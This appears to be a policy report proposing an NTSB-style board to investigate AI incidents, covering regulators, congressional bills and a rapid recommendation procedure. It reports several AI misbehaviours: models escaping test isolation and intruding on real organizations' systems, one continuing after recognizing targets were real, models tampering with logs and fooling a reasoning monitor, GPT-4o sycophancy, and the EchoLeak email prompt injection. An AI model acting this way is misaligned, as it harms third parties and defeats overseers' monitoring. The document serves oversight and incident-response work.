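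The center tests models for dangerous abilities and weaknesses, and relies on companies' cooperation. Its annual budget is $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. The center hired a director in April and dismissed him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. In August, members of Congress began asking why the center had stopped publishing its reports on the safety of AI systems.

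Two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry the White House could change or suppress findings that the industry dislikes. Others think closer ties to the president could bring the center more influence and money. Both could happen, but an investigator must be able to publish a finding that embarrasses the government, as the NTSB did after the Washington collision.

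The center's formal role is also hard to establish from outside. In June 2026 Trump issued Executive Order 14409, which asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release (Cameron, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, 2026). The arrangement is voluntary and includes no authority to approve or block a release (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). Officials finished the detailed framework in August but had not published it a month later (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). In October Conner called the result a "de facto" licensing system and noted that the public still did not know which models it covered (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026). Without the text, outsiders can't tell what officials would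 do if a model caused trouble after its release.

The White House has also turned to private auditors. On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, signed a voluntary accord centered on independent audits and internal controls. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), they later agreed that by 31 December they would hire outside auditors and form internal teams to monitor model safety. By the end of January 2027 they should have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

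An auditor inside a company might have found the Philadelphia tip sooner than any government office. But the accord sets no date for auditors to finish their work, and the company pays them. To give early warning, auditors would need permission to tell an outside body about an urgent danger without first asking the company.

The UK's AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, has far more money and continues to publish research. It tests models before and after release by agreement with their developers. It is not a regulator, and the government set it up without legal power to demand access, require incident reports or stop a release.

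The institute could still issue something very like an urgent recommendation, since the NTSB's recommendations aren't binding either. But it lacks the NTSB's legal right to evidence. A developer that expected criticism could withhold its records, and the institute would have to rely on its own tests.

### Who can make a company act?

The US government has already forced an AI company to withdraw models within days. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. Chen (2026) reported in *Anthropic is complying with a government order* that the government ordered the company that Friday to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, wherever they were. The Commerce Department issued the order after officials reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards, according to Chow (2026) in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models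 over security risks*.

Anthropic took both models offline to comply with the order, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). Stanciuc's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* (2026) reports that the company disabled them worldwide, including for Americans, and called the order disproportionate.

The June order was as fast as the FAA's grounding of the MD-11 but much less informative. The FAA had at least named the unsafe condition. Anthropic said the government had given no specific details of its security concern, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Orders Anthropic To Halt Foreign Access* (2026), a Reuters story. Other developers could not learn from the order whether their own models had the same weakness.

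Export controls are also a poor fit for most AI incidents, because they govern who may receive a technology. They could keep a dangerous model from foreign users but would not obviously stop an American company from testing it on an American police website. They also require less justification from officials. The Commerce Department does not need good cause to skip public comment, because the Export Control Reform Act, the usual basis for such controls, exempts them from the Administrative Procedure Act.

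CISA has a better-defined emergency power over a much narrower group. It can issue an emergency directive in response to a "known or reasonably suspected" threat to the information security of federal agencies. The directive binds civilian agencies, but not the military, the intelligence agencies, state governments or private companies.

CISA used the power on Sunday 13 December 2020, the day a security company revealed that hackers had hidden malicious code in updates to Orion, a network management program made by SolarWinds. CISA ordered civilian agencies to disconnect or shut down the affected versions immediately and report back by noon on Monday. Its reasons were that hackers were already exploiting the program, many agencies used it, and a successful intrusion would do grave damage. CISA acted on this finding of hazard months before the US government formally blamed Russia's foreign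 intelligence service in April 2021.

CISA could use the same power to make agencies stop using an AI model that was leaking their data. It could not protect other users or order the developer to repair the model, though companies often follow the agency's public advice. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes an August 2026 report that urged the government to designate AI as critical infrastructure, with CISA as the lead agency. The designation would give the industry access to federal services and tools, but only Congress could extend CISA's emergency directives to private companies.

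The European Commission has the widest formal powers of any body in the table. Through the AI Office, it can demand documents from the provider of a general-purpose model and evaluate the model itself, with access to its source code if necessary. Where "necessary and appropriate," it can then ask the provider to restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. This is a request under the Act, but a provider that ignores it can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

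These enforcement powers began to apply only on 2 August 2026. For general-purpose models, the Act has no equivalent of an emergency AD. The AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider before it requests anything, and the Commission must hear the provider before it imposes a fine. To act within days, the AI Office could skip the optional dialogue and rely on the threat of a later fine.

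### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The nearest precedent for an AI board is the Cyber Safety Review Board, a former US body that investigated major computer security failures. President Biden created it by executive order in May 2021, after the SolarWinds attack. Its part-time members were senior officials and experts from private companies.

| Subject | Review began | Report published | Time taken |
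|---|---|---|---|
| Log4j, a flaw in widely used software | February 2022 | July 2022 | 5 months |
| Lapsus$, a group of hackers | December 2022 | August 2023 | 8 months |
| Theft of officials' email from Microsoft's servers | August 2023 | April 2024 | 8 months |
| Salt Typhoon, Chinese hacking of telephone companies | Late 2024 | None before the members' dismissal | Unfinished |

The Board finished its reviews faster than the NTSB usually does, but it appears to have published no recommendations before any of its final reports. In the Microsoft case, hackers had obtained a signing key that let them forge access to email accounts. Microsoft still did not know how they had got it when the report came out, but the Board recommended changes to how cloud companies manage such keys. Those recommendations did not depend on knowing how the hackers got the key, so the Board could have issued some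 of them months earlier.

CISA and the companies could warn users before the Cyber Safety Review Board finished a review, so early advice from the Board was less necessary. CISA issued an emergency directive on Log4j in December 2021, before the Board had met. An AI board would have no such partner outside cybersecurity.

The Board also had no power to subpoena evidence. Even so, after repeated questions from the Board, Microsoft corrected a public account of how the key had probably been stolen. But the company was cooperating and had government contracts to protect.

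On 20 January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security ended the membership of all its advisory committees, including the Board, while the Salt Typhoon review was under way. The department could do this with a letter because the Board had no statute of its own. The NTSB has one, so a cabinet secretary cannot dissolve it during an investigation.

### Proposals for an AI investigation board

In 2024, Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) proposed a national system for reporting AI incidents. It would combine mandatory reports from companies, voluntary reports and reports from the public, and an independent agency would investigate. In 2025 they set out what a mandatory report should contain, including the type and severity of the harm and technical data about the AI system. The Future Society, a non-profit group, has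 also taken up the idea of an investigation board, in a report from its Athens Roundtable on AI and the rule of law.

CSET's work is mainly about collecting good data and learning from it over time. A board that issued urgent recommendations would need the same data much sooner, even if it was rougher. The EU lets providers send an incomplete report and add to it later, which would suit such a board better than a long form.

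Since 2024, Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has been able to give a company temporary relief from some state rules while the company tests a product. In return, the company must immediately report any harm to consumers, privacy breach or unauthorized use of data. The office can respond by removing the company from the program, but the program covers only companies that choose to take part.

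### Three bills in Congress

Congress is considering three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). None would override stronger state laws, so California's and New York's reporting rules could continue.

| Bill | Who would test models | Main power | Closest thing to an interim measure |
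|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Independent verification organizations | Evaluations, without binding federal safety standards | Power to block a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Independent verification organizations | Approval before any advanced model's release | Refusal of approval |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft; Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Government evaluators inside companies | Binding safety standards | Emergency orders to halt |

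The SAFE AI Act comes closest to creating an AI equivalent of aviation's emergency airworthiness directive. The Secretary of Commerce could issue halting orders almost as soon as the bill became law, while most of its other measures would wait 18 months. Starting with this power makes sense if a disaster could happen in the meantime, but the Secretary could then stop a model long before the evaluators who could supply the evidence were in place. Early orders might therefore come with little public explanation, like the one in June.

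Licensing under the MONITOR Act would mainly address dangers that testers could find before release. The Philadelphia tip came from a model that was already on the market, and Anthropic's own staff had given it the task. Testing before release would have helped only if a tester had thought to try something similar.

Hashim and colleagues don't describe a separate investigator like the NTSB in any of the bills. The Commerce Department might therefore have to investigate its own approval of an AI model. This kind of conflict led Congress to take the NTSB out of the Department of Transportation in the 1970s.

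None of the bills is close to becoming law. In early December, only the SAFE AI Act had support from both parties, and it had a single Republican backer. Over the summer, House committees approved 11 AI bills, including one that would require incident reports and outside audits, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

### The case against a new body

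The Trump administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them, the vice president said when the White House announced the September accord (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the accord as a continuation of self-regulation. A practical argument for this approach is that developers hold the records, understand their own systems and can switch off a test in minutes, while a government board would first have to ask what had happened. The weakness is that developers may not look for incidents. Anthropic acted on its cybersecurity tests within a day, but that was about three months after the first incident.

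A second objection is that an investigator could make companies more secretive. Anthropic itself disclosed the Philadelphia tip, and Fortune reported that OpenAI had disclosed six cases of "unexpected or concerning" behavior in September. If disclosure led to subpoenas and lawsuits, lawyers might advise companies to keep fewer records or search them less often. In aviation, federal law partly addresses this problem by barring the use of NTSB reports in lawsuits for damages. Congress could protect an AI board's findings in the same way, though the underlying facts would still be available to anyone who sued.

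Staffing may be harder to solve. CAISI has struggled to keep a director, and a new board would compete with it and with much richer companies for the same few specialists. OpenAI has called for more money and support for CAISI. Expanding it would probably be quicker than creating a new board, but Congress would also need to give it a legal right to evidence and the freedom to publish.

Many AI systems already have a regulator, too. On 2 October 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another car had thrown into its path. It stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days later, with immediate effect, and said the company had misrepresented safety information about its vehicles. The department could act without a new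 AI agency because it had issued the permits and could take them away.

This is a good reason to leave driverless cars to transport regulators and medical software to the FDA. The reason is weaker for a general-purpose model, which can do harm in places that no single regulator oversees. In Philadelphia, a company was testing the model internally, the website belonged to the police, and neither the model nor the website needed a permit from anyone who could have suspended the test.

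## How could an AI investigative body act within days?

An AI investigative body with a right to evidence and the freedom to publish could issue an urgent recommendation about five days after learning of an incident. No existing body works this way, but a proposed procedure that borrows from the NTSB, the FAA and the CDC could have nine steps. The time limits are untested guesses at what a small staff could manage.

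| Step | Time limit | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Trigger | Start | A credible report that a model acted without permission, or that a barrier meant to contain it was missing |
| 2. Preservation of evidence | 6 hours | Only the report, from which staff list the logs, model versions and test setups to keep |
| 3. Written hazard finding | Day 2 | Activity logs of the event, the exact model version, and the model's tools and permissions |
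| 4. Choice of measure | Day 2 | System documentation, recent changes and the likely cost |
| 5. Quick check | Day 4 | The draft, with enough of the logs for outsiders to test it |
| 6. Approval by a quorum | Day 5 | The finding, the draft and any objections |
| 7. Issue to every developer exposed | Day 5 | A list of who uses the same model, tool or contractor |
| 8. Reply | 7 days after issue | Each recipient's account of what it checked and found |
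| 9. Review | 90 days after issue | The replies, any later incidents and the investigation's results so far |

The full investigation would continue in the meantime. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, says a thorough inquiry into a model's misbehavior could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. It said narrower first inquiries could establish basic facts sooner.

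### What starts the clock

The trigger should not depend on harm. A credible report that a model had acted on a real system without permission would be enough.

The body should accept reports from anyone, because developers and victims can both miss an incident. In July 2026, OpenAI did not know that its models were attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). When Anthropic found that its models had entered the systems of three organizations, the two it could reach had not noticed the intrusions.

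One developer's public statement can also prompt checks across the rest of the industry. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July. Anthropic began searching its own test records two days later and had found three incidents by the following day, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). An AI investigative body could have asked every large developer to run the same search that week.

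A low threshold would bring in many trivial reports. Staff could sort them by asking whether the event might soon happen again with worse results. If not, it could wait for an ordinary investigation.

### Keeping the evidence

The body's first message should tell the developer what evidence to keep, which it can do before anyone has interpreted that evidence. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident*, a forum post that its author calls an early-stage proposal, suggests spending the first six hours securing logs and recording model versions. The developer has the fastest access to the evidence, but also has financial and reputational reasons to settle on an explanation quickly.

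*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists three kinds of evidence that investigators need when an incident involves an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser.

- Activity logs record what went into the model and what came out, including its instructions, the web pages it read, its written reasoning and its actions.
- System documentation covers the exact version of the model and the software around it, the settings in use, and recent changes to either.
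- Tool information covers what each tool allowed the model to do, how the model gained access to it, and the tool's state before and after the event.

Some of this evidence disappears quickly. In 2025 Anthropic kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI let some approved customers opt out of storage altogether. Ezell and colleagues recommend a default storage period that the developer extends when an incident needs more investigation. If a customer has opted out, though, there may be no logs for a preservation letter to protect.

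The letter must also cover the model itself. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* reports that the main model was no longer available to question by the time outside investigators examined the Hugging Face attack. Greenblatt (2026), one of those investigators, also reported that the models had tried to tamper with logs, so developers should store records where the models under test cannot reach them.

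The body should ask the developer to keep far more records than it needs for its first finding. Anthropic's original search covered about 141,000 test runs but missed a set of records. The company didn't find a fourth incident, from January, until August, when it was gathering transcripts for METR to examine. It reported in September that it had then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Without the outside review, the January incident might have gone unnoticed.

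A preservation letter needs little justification, since complying takes only storage and some of the developer's staff time. In the summer of 2026, a group of Republican state attorneys general sent OpenAI a similar request about the Hugging Face attack, according to *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026), a Reuters story in Claims Journal.

### Writing the hazard finding

The hazard finding should fit on one page. It needs to explain what the model did, what condition made that possible, who else probably has the same condition, and what could happen next time. It should end with a list of what investigators do not yet know.

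The finding behind an urgent recommendation can usually leave out the model's motives. Ezell and colleagues divide the causes of incidents into three groups. System factors come from how the developer trained and built the agent. Contextual factors come from its task, its tools and the information it encountered. Cognitive errors are failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly, though they don't claim that a model thinks like a person. Investigators can often establish the context within a day, because permissions and network settings are on record. They need far more time to explain why training produced a certain behavior.

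A flaw in an AI system can be fixed before it is fully explained. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant, let an outsider make Copilot disclose confidential data by sending an email. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it in 2025. Ezell and colleagues point out that the public evidence did not show whether Copilot had mistaken the email's hidden commands for a user's request or had identified them as malicious and obeyed anyway, but users needed the fix in either case.

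A harmful act alone does not show that a model was working against its developer's wishes. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* calls the follow-up investigation "model forensics" and notes that when researchers have examined worrying behavior closely, they have mostly found benign explanations. This work requires much more access than identifying a hazard does. The Decoder reported that METR wants outside investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts and interview staff.

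### Six measures, from mildest to strictest

After weighing costs against the harm prevented, the body should choose the mildest measure that deals with the danger.

| Measure | What the recipient does | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | Looks for the same problem in its own records | Anthropic's appeal to other developers to review their tests | Recipients may do nothing |
| Configuration check | Confirms that a barrier or permission is set as intended | Testing whether a machine is really offline | Misses unknown flaws in the barrier |
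| Added monitoring | Watches for the behavior and, if possible, blocks it | Anthropic's automatic detector for attempts to leave a test environment | The monitor can be fooled |
| Removal of a tool | Takes away web access, payments or another ability | Anthropic's suspension of live internet access in its internal tests | Prevents legitimate work too |
| Rollback | Restores an earlier version of the model | OpenAI's GPT-4o in April 2025 | The earlier version may be no safer |
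| Suspension | Stops the test or takes the model offline | Anthropic's pause in outside cybersecurity tests | May stop useful safety work |

The order is only approximate, because removing a tool that nobody uses is easier than monitoring millions of conversations. A developer can also combine measures. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company paused its cybersecurity tests while it built a detector that blocks a suspicious action, ends the task and alerts a person.

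A recommendation for more monitoring should specify what the monitor reads and whether it can intervene. Anthropic tried several monitors on records of its incidents. Those that could block actions as they happened caught the behavior reliably, but one that examined the model's written reasoning afterward missed the most serious incident. The model had written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this as true.

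Rolling back to an earlier model can also make things worse. When Anthropic recreated part of the most serious incident in a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. The figure was about 30 per cent for its successor, Mythos 5.1, and for another newer model, Opus 5. Replacing Mythos 5.1 with Mythos 5 would therefore probably have increased the danger.

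None of the six measures can undo every kind of harm. *AIR* (2026) tests a system that detects an agent's mistake, contains it, repairs the damage and writes a rule to prevent a repeat. In some of the incidents, the damage could not be repaired because the action was irreversible. An agent that can delete records or send money needs a measure that works before the agent acts.

### Checking, voting and sending

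The quick check should take no more than two days. Two or three outside experts would consider whether the facts were right, whether the measure would work and whether it could cause new harm. The developer could correct errors and suggest a cheaper measure that worked as well, but it could not delay the vote.

There is a precedent for using a small outside team. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent a total of six days at OpenAI's premises examining the Hugging Face attack. Two were on METR's staff and the third came from the research group Redwood Research. However, Fortune reported that OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. A reader of their report complained on the forum LessWrong that they had also been limited to seven questions. A narrow scope suits a quick check, but the investigative body should set that scope itself.

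Anthropic later gave METR broader terms for a longer inquiry. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the dates of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information, but it still depends on the company's consent. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams noted that everyone known to have examined the Hugging Face attack also depended on such consent. The experts called for a federal investigator that could compel evidence.

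The body's members should then vote, because they must weigh the burden on the public as well as technical facts. Three of five members could approve the milder measures by secure written ballot within a day. A rollback or suspension burdens the public more, so it could require four votes and a review after 30 days instead of 90. Members with a financial interest in any recipient would recuse themselves, and the body would publish any dissent.

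The recommendation should go to every developer that could have the same problem. Staff can identify these developers by asking who uses the same model, tool or contractor. Each letter should name the recipient's system where possible, as the NTSB's letters to bridge owners named their bridges.

A reply within seven days is reasonable for a simple check. For comparison, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) sent OpenAI a much longer list of questions on 9 September and asked for answers by 24 September. Each recipient could report that it had complied, describe an equivalent measure, or refuse and explain why. The body would publish the answers without details that could help an attacker.

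The recommendation would lapse on its review date unless the members renewed it. This would keep it from outliving its purpose, as the restriction on blood donors did. But a useful measure could lapse because the members were busy, so staff should circulate the evidence for renewal two weeks before the review date.

### The tests that were connected to the internet

In a common kind of cybersecurity test, an AI model has to find information hidden on a fictional company's computers. In 2026 several developers discovered that their models had entered real organizations' systems during such tests.

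- 21 July: OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, in which its models had broken out of an isolated test environment.
- 30 July: Anthropic disclosed three incidents.
- 5 August: Meta disclosed one, according to CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*.
- 9 September: Anthropic disclosed its fourth incident and revised its explanation of the first three.
- September: Google confirmed that its models had also entered companies' systems, the Indian Express reported.

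Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access. In fact, a misconfiguration had left the test machines online, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the contractor that provided the test environment, knew. If an AI body had started work on 30 July, it could have sent this sentence to every developer and testing contractor by 4 August:

> Hypothetical urgent recommendation: Before each cybersecurity test that is supposed to run offline, check directly that the AI model cannot reach the internet, and postpone the test if it can.

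Anthropic's first disclosure contained enough evidence for the hazard finding.

| Question | Answer available on 30 July |
|---|---|
| What happened? | Models entered the systems of three real organizations, in six test runs |
| What made it possible? | Test machines were online when both companies thought they were not |
| Who else might have the problem? | Irregular's other customers, and anyone who relied on a setting without testing it |
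| What could happen next time? | Another intrusion, by a model running without the safeguards added to released versions |
| What was unknown? | Why some of the models carried on after signs that the systems were real |

The last answer changed considerably over the next six weeks. In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, which had apparently mistaken the real systems for part of the exercise. In September it concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased toward that belief and that they had been reckless. It also admitted that it should not have made "such strong claims about what Claude believed" based on the model's own statements. It examined the training of Mythos 5 but could not find a single root cause.

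The recommendation to isolate tests holds whether a model is mistaken, biased or reckless, because a model that cannot reach an outside system cannot enter it. Of the three models in the first disclosure, one recognized that its target was real and continued, another reasoned its way back to thinking it was in a simulation, and the third eventually stopped. An offline test would have contained all three. Anthropic still believed in September that isolating the tests as intended would have prevented the incidents.

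Meta's disclosure supported the finding that others were exposed. Irregular told Reuters that Meta's incident involved the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" as Anthropic's. A body that had asked Irregular for its customer list on 30 July could have contacted Meta before the news came out.

On 31 August Anthropic published practices for outside organizations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards. One was to verify the network configuration before every test. The investigative body in this hypothetical would have recommended this to the whole industry 27 days earlier.

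It is hard to say how many intrusions that would have prevented. Anthropic had already stopped its own cybersecurity tests on 23 July, and Irregular said in early August that it had no open issues. The main benefit would have been at other contractors and developers, and it is unclear how many of them had machines online by mistake.

The check would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face either, because OpenAI's models used a previously unknown flaw to escape a properly isolated environment. It also would not have helped in an incident the UK's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August, because the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. Tests with internet access need active monitoring and clear limits. Anthropic now asks testers to write a limit as an instruction, such as "You should not access the internet," instead of stating that the model has no access. A false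 statement may lead the model to doubt whether the systems it finds are real.

The recommendation would have come up for renewal on 2 November. By then Anthropic had also reported unintended actions on real websites during other kinds of tests, so the members would have had good reason to renew it and consider widening it.

### Changing a hosted model

An aircraft order takes effect one aircraft at a time, but a developer can change a hosted model, which runs on computers it controls, for everyone at once. OpenAI did this in April 2025 after an update made GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, excessively flattering and agreeable. The behavior was more than an annoyance, because the model also validated users' doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the sequence:

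- 24 and 25 April: OpenAI released the update.
- 27 April: after two days of monitoring, the company decided that the behavior was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation.
- 28 April: it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.
- 2 May: it published an "early assessment" of the cause, which was that several changes to training had combined badly.

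ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The rollback was complete four days after the update had reached everyone, and it didn't need thousands of mechanics to load it, as the A320 fix did. OpenAI also used a mild measure to reduce the harm while it prepared a stricter one, and it acted before it could explain the fault.

Acting fast is risky because a bad correction can also reach everyone at once. OpenAI took a day to complete the rollback, partly to avoid causing new problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reported that the company restored the old version for free users first and for paying users later. An AI investigative body could ask for a staged change like this when the danger allows a few hours' delay. It should also ask the developer to keep a working copy of the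 faulty version so that the correction does not remove the evidence.

### Models that nobody can recall

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone can then download the model and run it on their own computers. Roetzer pointed out in a Marketing AI Institute article that OpenAI could not have rolled back GPT-4o if it had released the model this way.

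The developer can still help people who want protection by publishing a corrected version and warning users. Websites that distribute the weights can help by withdrawing the faulty version, and companies that run the model for customers can help by replacing it.

Measures applied to a model's surroundings are more dependable. A tester who runs an open-weight model can disconnect the machine from the internet as easily as one who tests a hosted model, so the hypothetical recommendation would work for both. An online service can also refuse suspicious requests without knowing which model sent them.

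There is no remedy once a dangerous model reaches someone who means to misuse it. The best chance to prevent misuse is before release, but Reuters reported in August that the Trump administration had told developers it would exclude open-weight models from its planned voluntary safety tests.

### When the failure does not happen again

Engineers can often test a suspect aircraft part until it breaks, but a language model can behave differently when given the same task twice because its output is partly random. Even after recording the exact version and settings, investigators may have to run the task many times.

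If a failure occurs with probability p in each run, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

A model that fails on average once in 100 runs has a 37 per cent chance of completing 100 runs without failing. Investigators would need about 300 runs to reduce that chance to 5 per cent. In each of Anthropic's incidents the model worked for between 10 and 34 hours, so 300 full repeats would take at least 3,000 hours of running time, although many could run in parallel.

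Rarer failures are even harder to detect. Anthropic's July review found intrusions in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, investigators would need about 70,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing even one. The rate was probably much higher in the tests that went wrong, since four of the six runs were repeats of the same test, but a spot check of a few dozen of all the runs would almost certainly have found no intrusions.

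Investigators can save time by restarting the model partway through the recorded event, a method called resampling. This can also show whether a single run made the model look safer than it is. When Anthropic resampled the model that had stopped its attack, the model continued the attack in most of the reruns, so the company concluded that the original outcome might have been lucky.

Resampling also lets investigators change the evidence shown to the model. When Anthropic made it clearer to Mythos 5 that the internet was real, the model more often acknowledged that it might do harm but behaved much the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. These results can help a developer choose a lasting remedy, but the investigative body can make a first recommendation without them.

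The body should not require anyone to reproduce a failure before it makes a hazard finding, because one well-documented event shows that the failure can happen. For the same reason, a series of tests in which the failure does not recur is weak evidence for letting a measure lapse.

Investigators can't find out how a model would treat a real organization's systems without putting one at risk. In Anthropic's recreation of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. The company was therefore cautious about what the results meant for the real world.

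### Warnings that could help attackers

A public warning about a flaw in an AI model could show people how to exploit it, a risk that a warning about a helicopter route doesn't carry. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident* suggests dividing the information by purpose. The public would learn whether the developer had restricted the model, why there was an investigation, who was conducting it and when to expect more news. Only people who needed the technical details to assess or fix the problem would receive them. Officials would have to name a specific risk to justify any secrecy, and they would have to review the decision later.

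Anthropic took a similar approach in July. It described all three incidents and promised to release one lightly edited transcript, but it held back the others to protect the organizations affected.

Publishing the hypothetical recommendation would cause little difficulty, because an instruction to check that a machine is offline reveals nothing useful to an attacker. Publishing is harder when the remedy reveals the flaw, as an instruction to disable one particular tool might. In that case, the body could write privately to the recipients first and publish when most had acted, or after 14 days at the latest. The fixed date would prevent a short delay from becoming permanent secrecy. The plan could still fail if a recipient leaked the letter.

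The body cannot warn users privately when thousands of unknown people have downloaded the model. If the flaw is easy to exploit and the remedy reveals it, publishing the recommendation will help attackers, but withholding it will leave users exposed. The members would have to judge, probably with very little evidence, how soon attackers were likely to find the flaw on their own.
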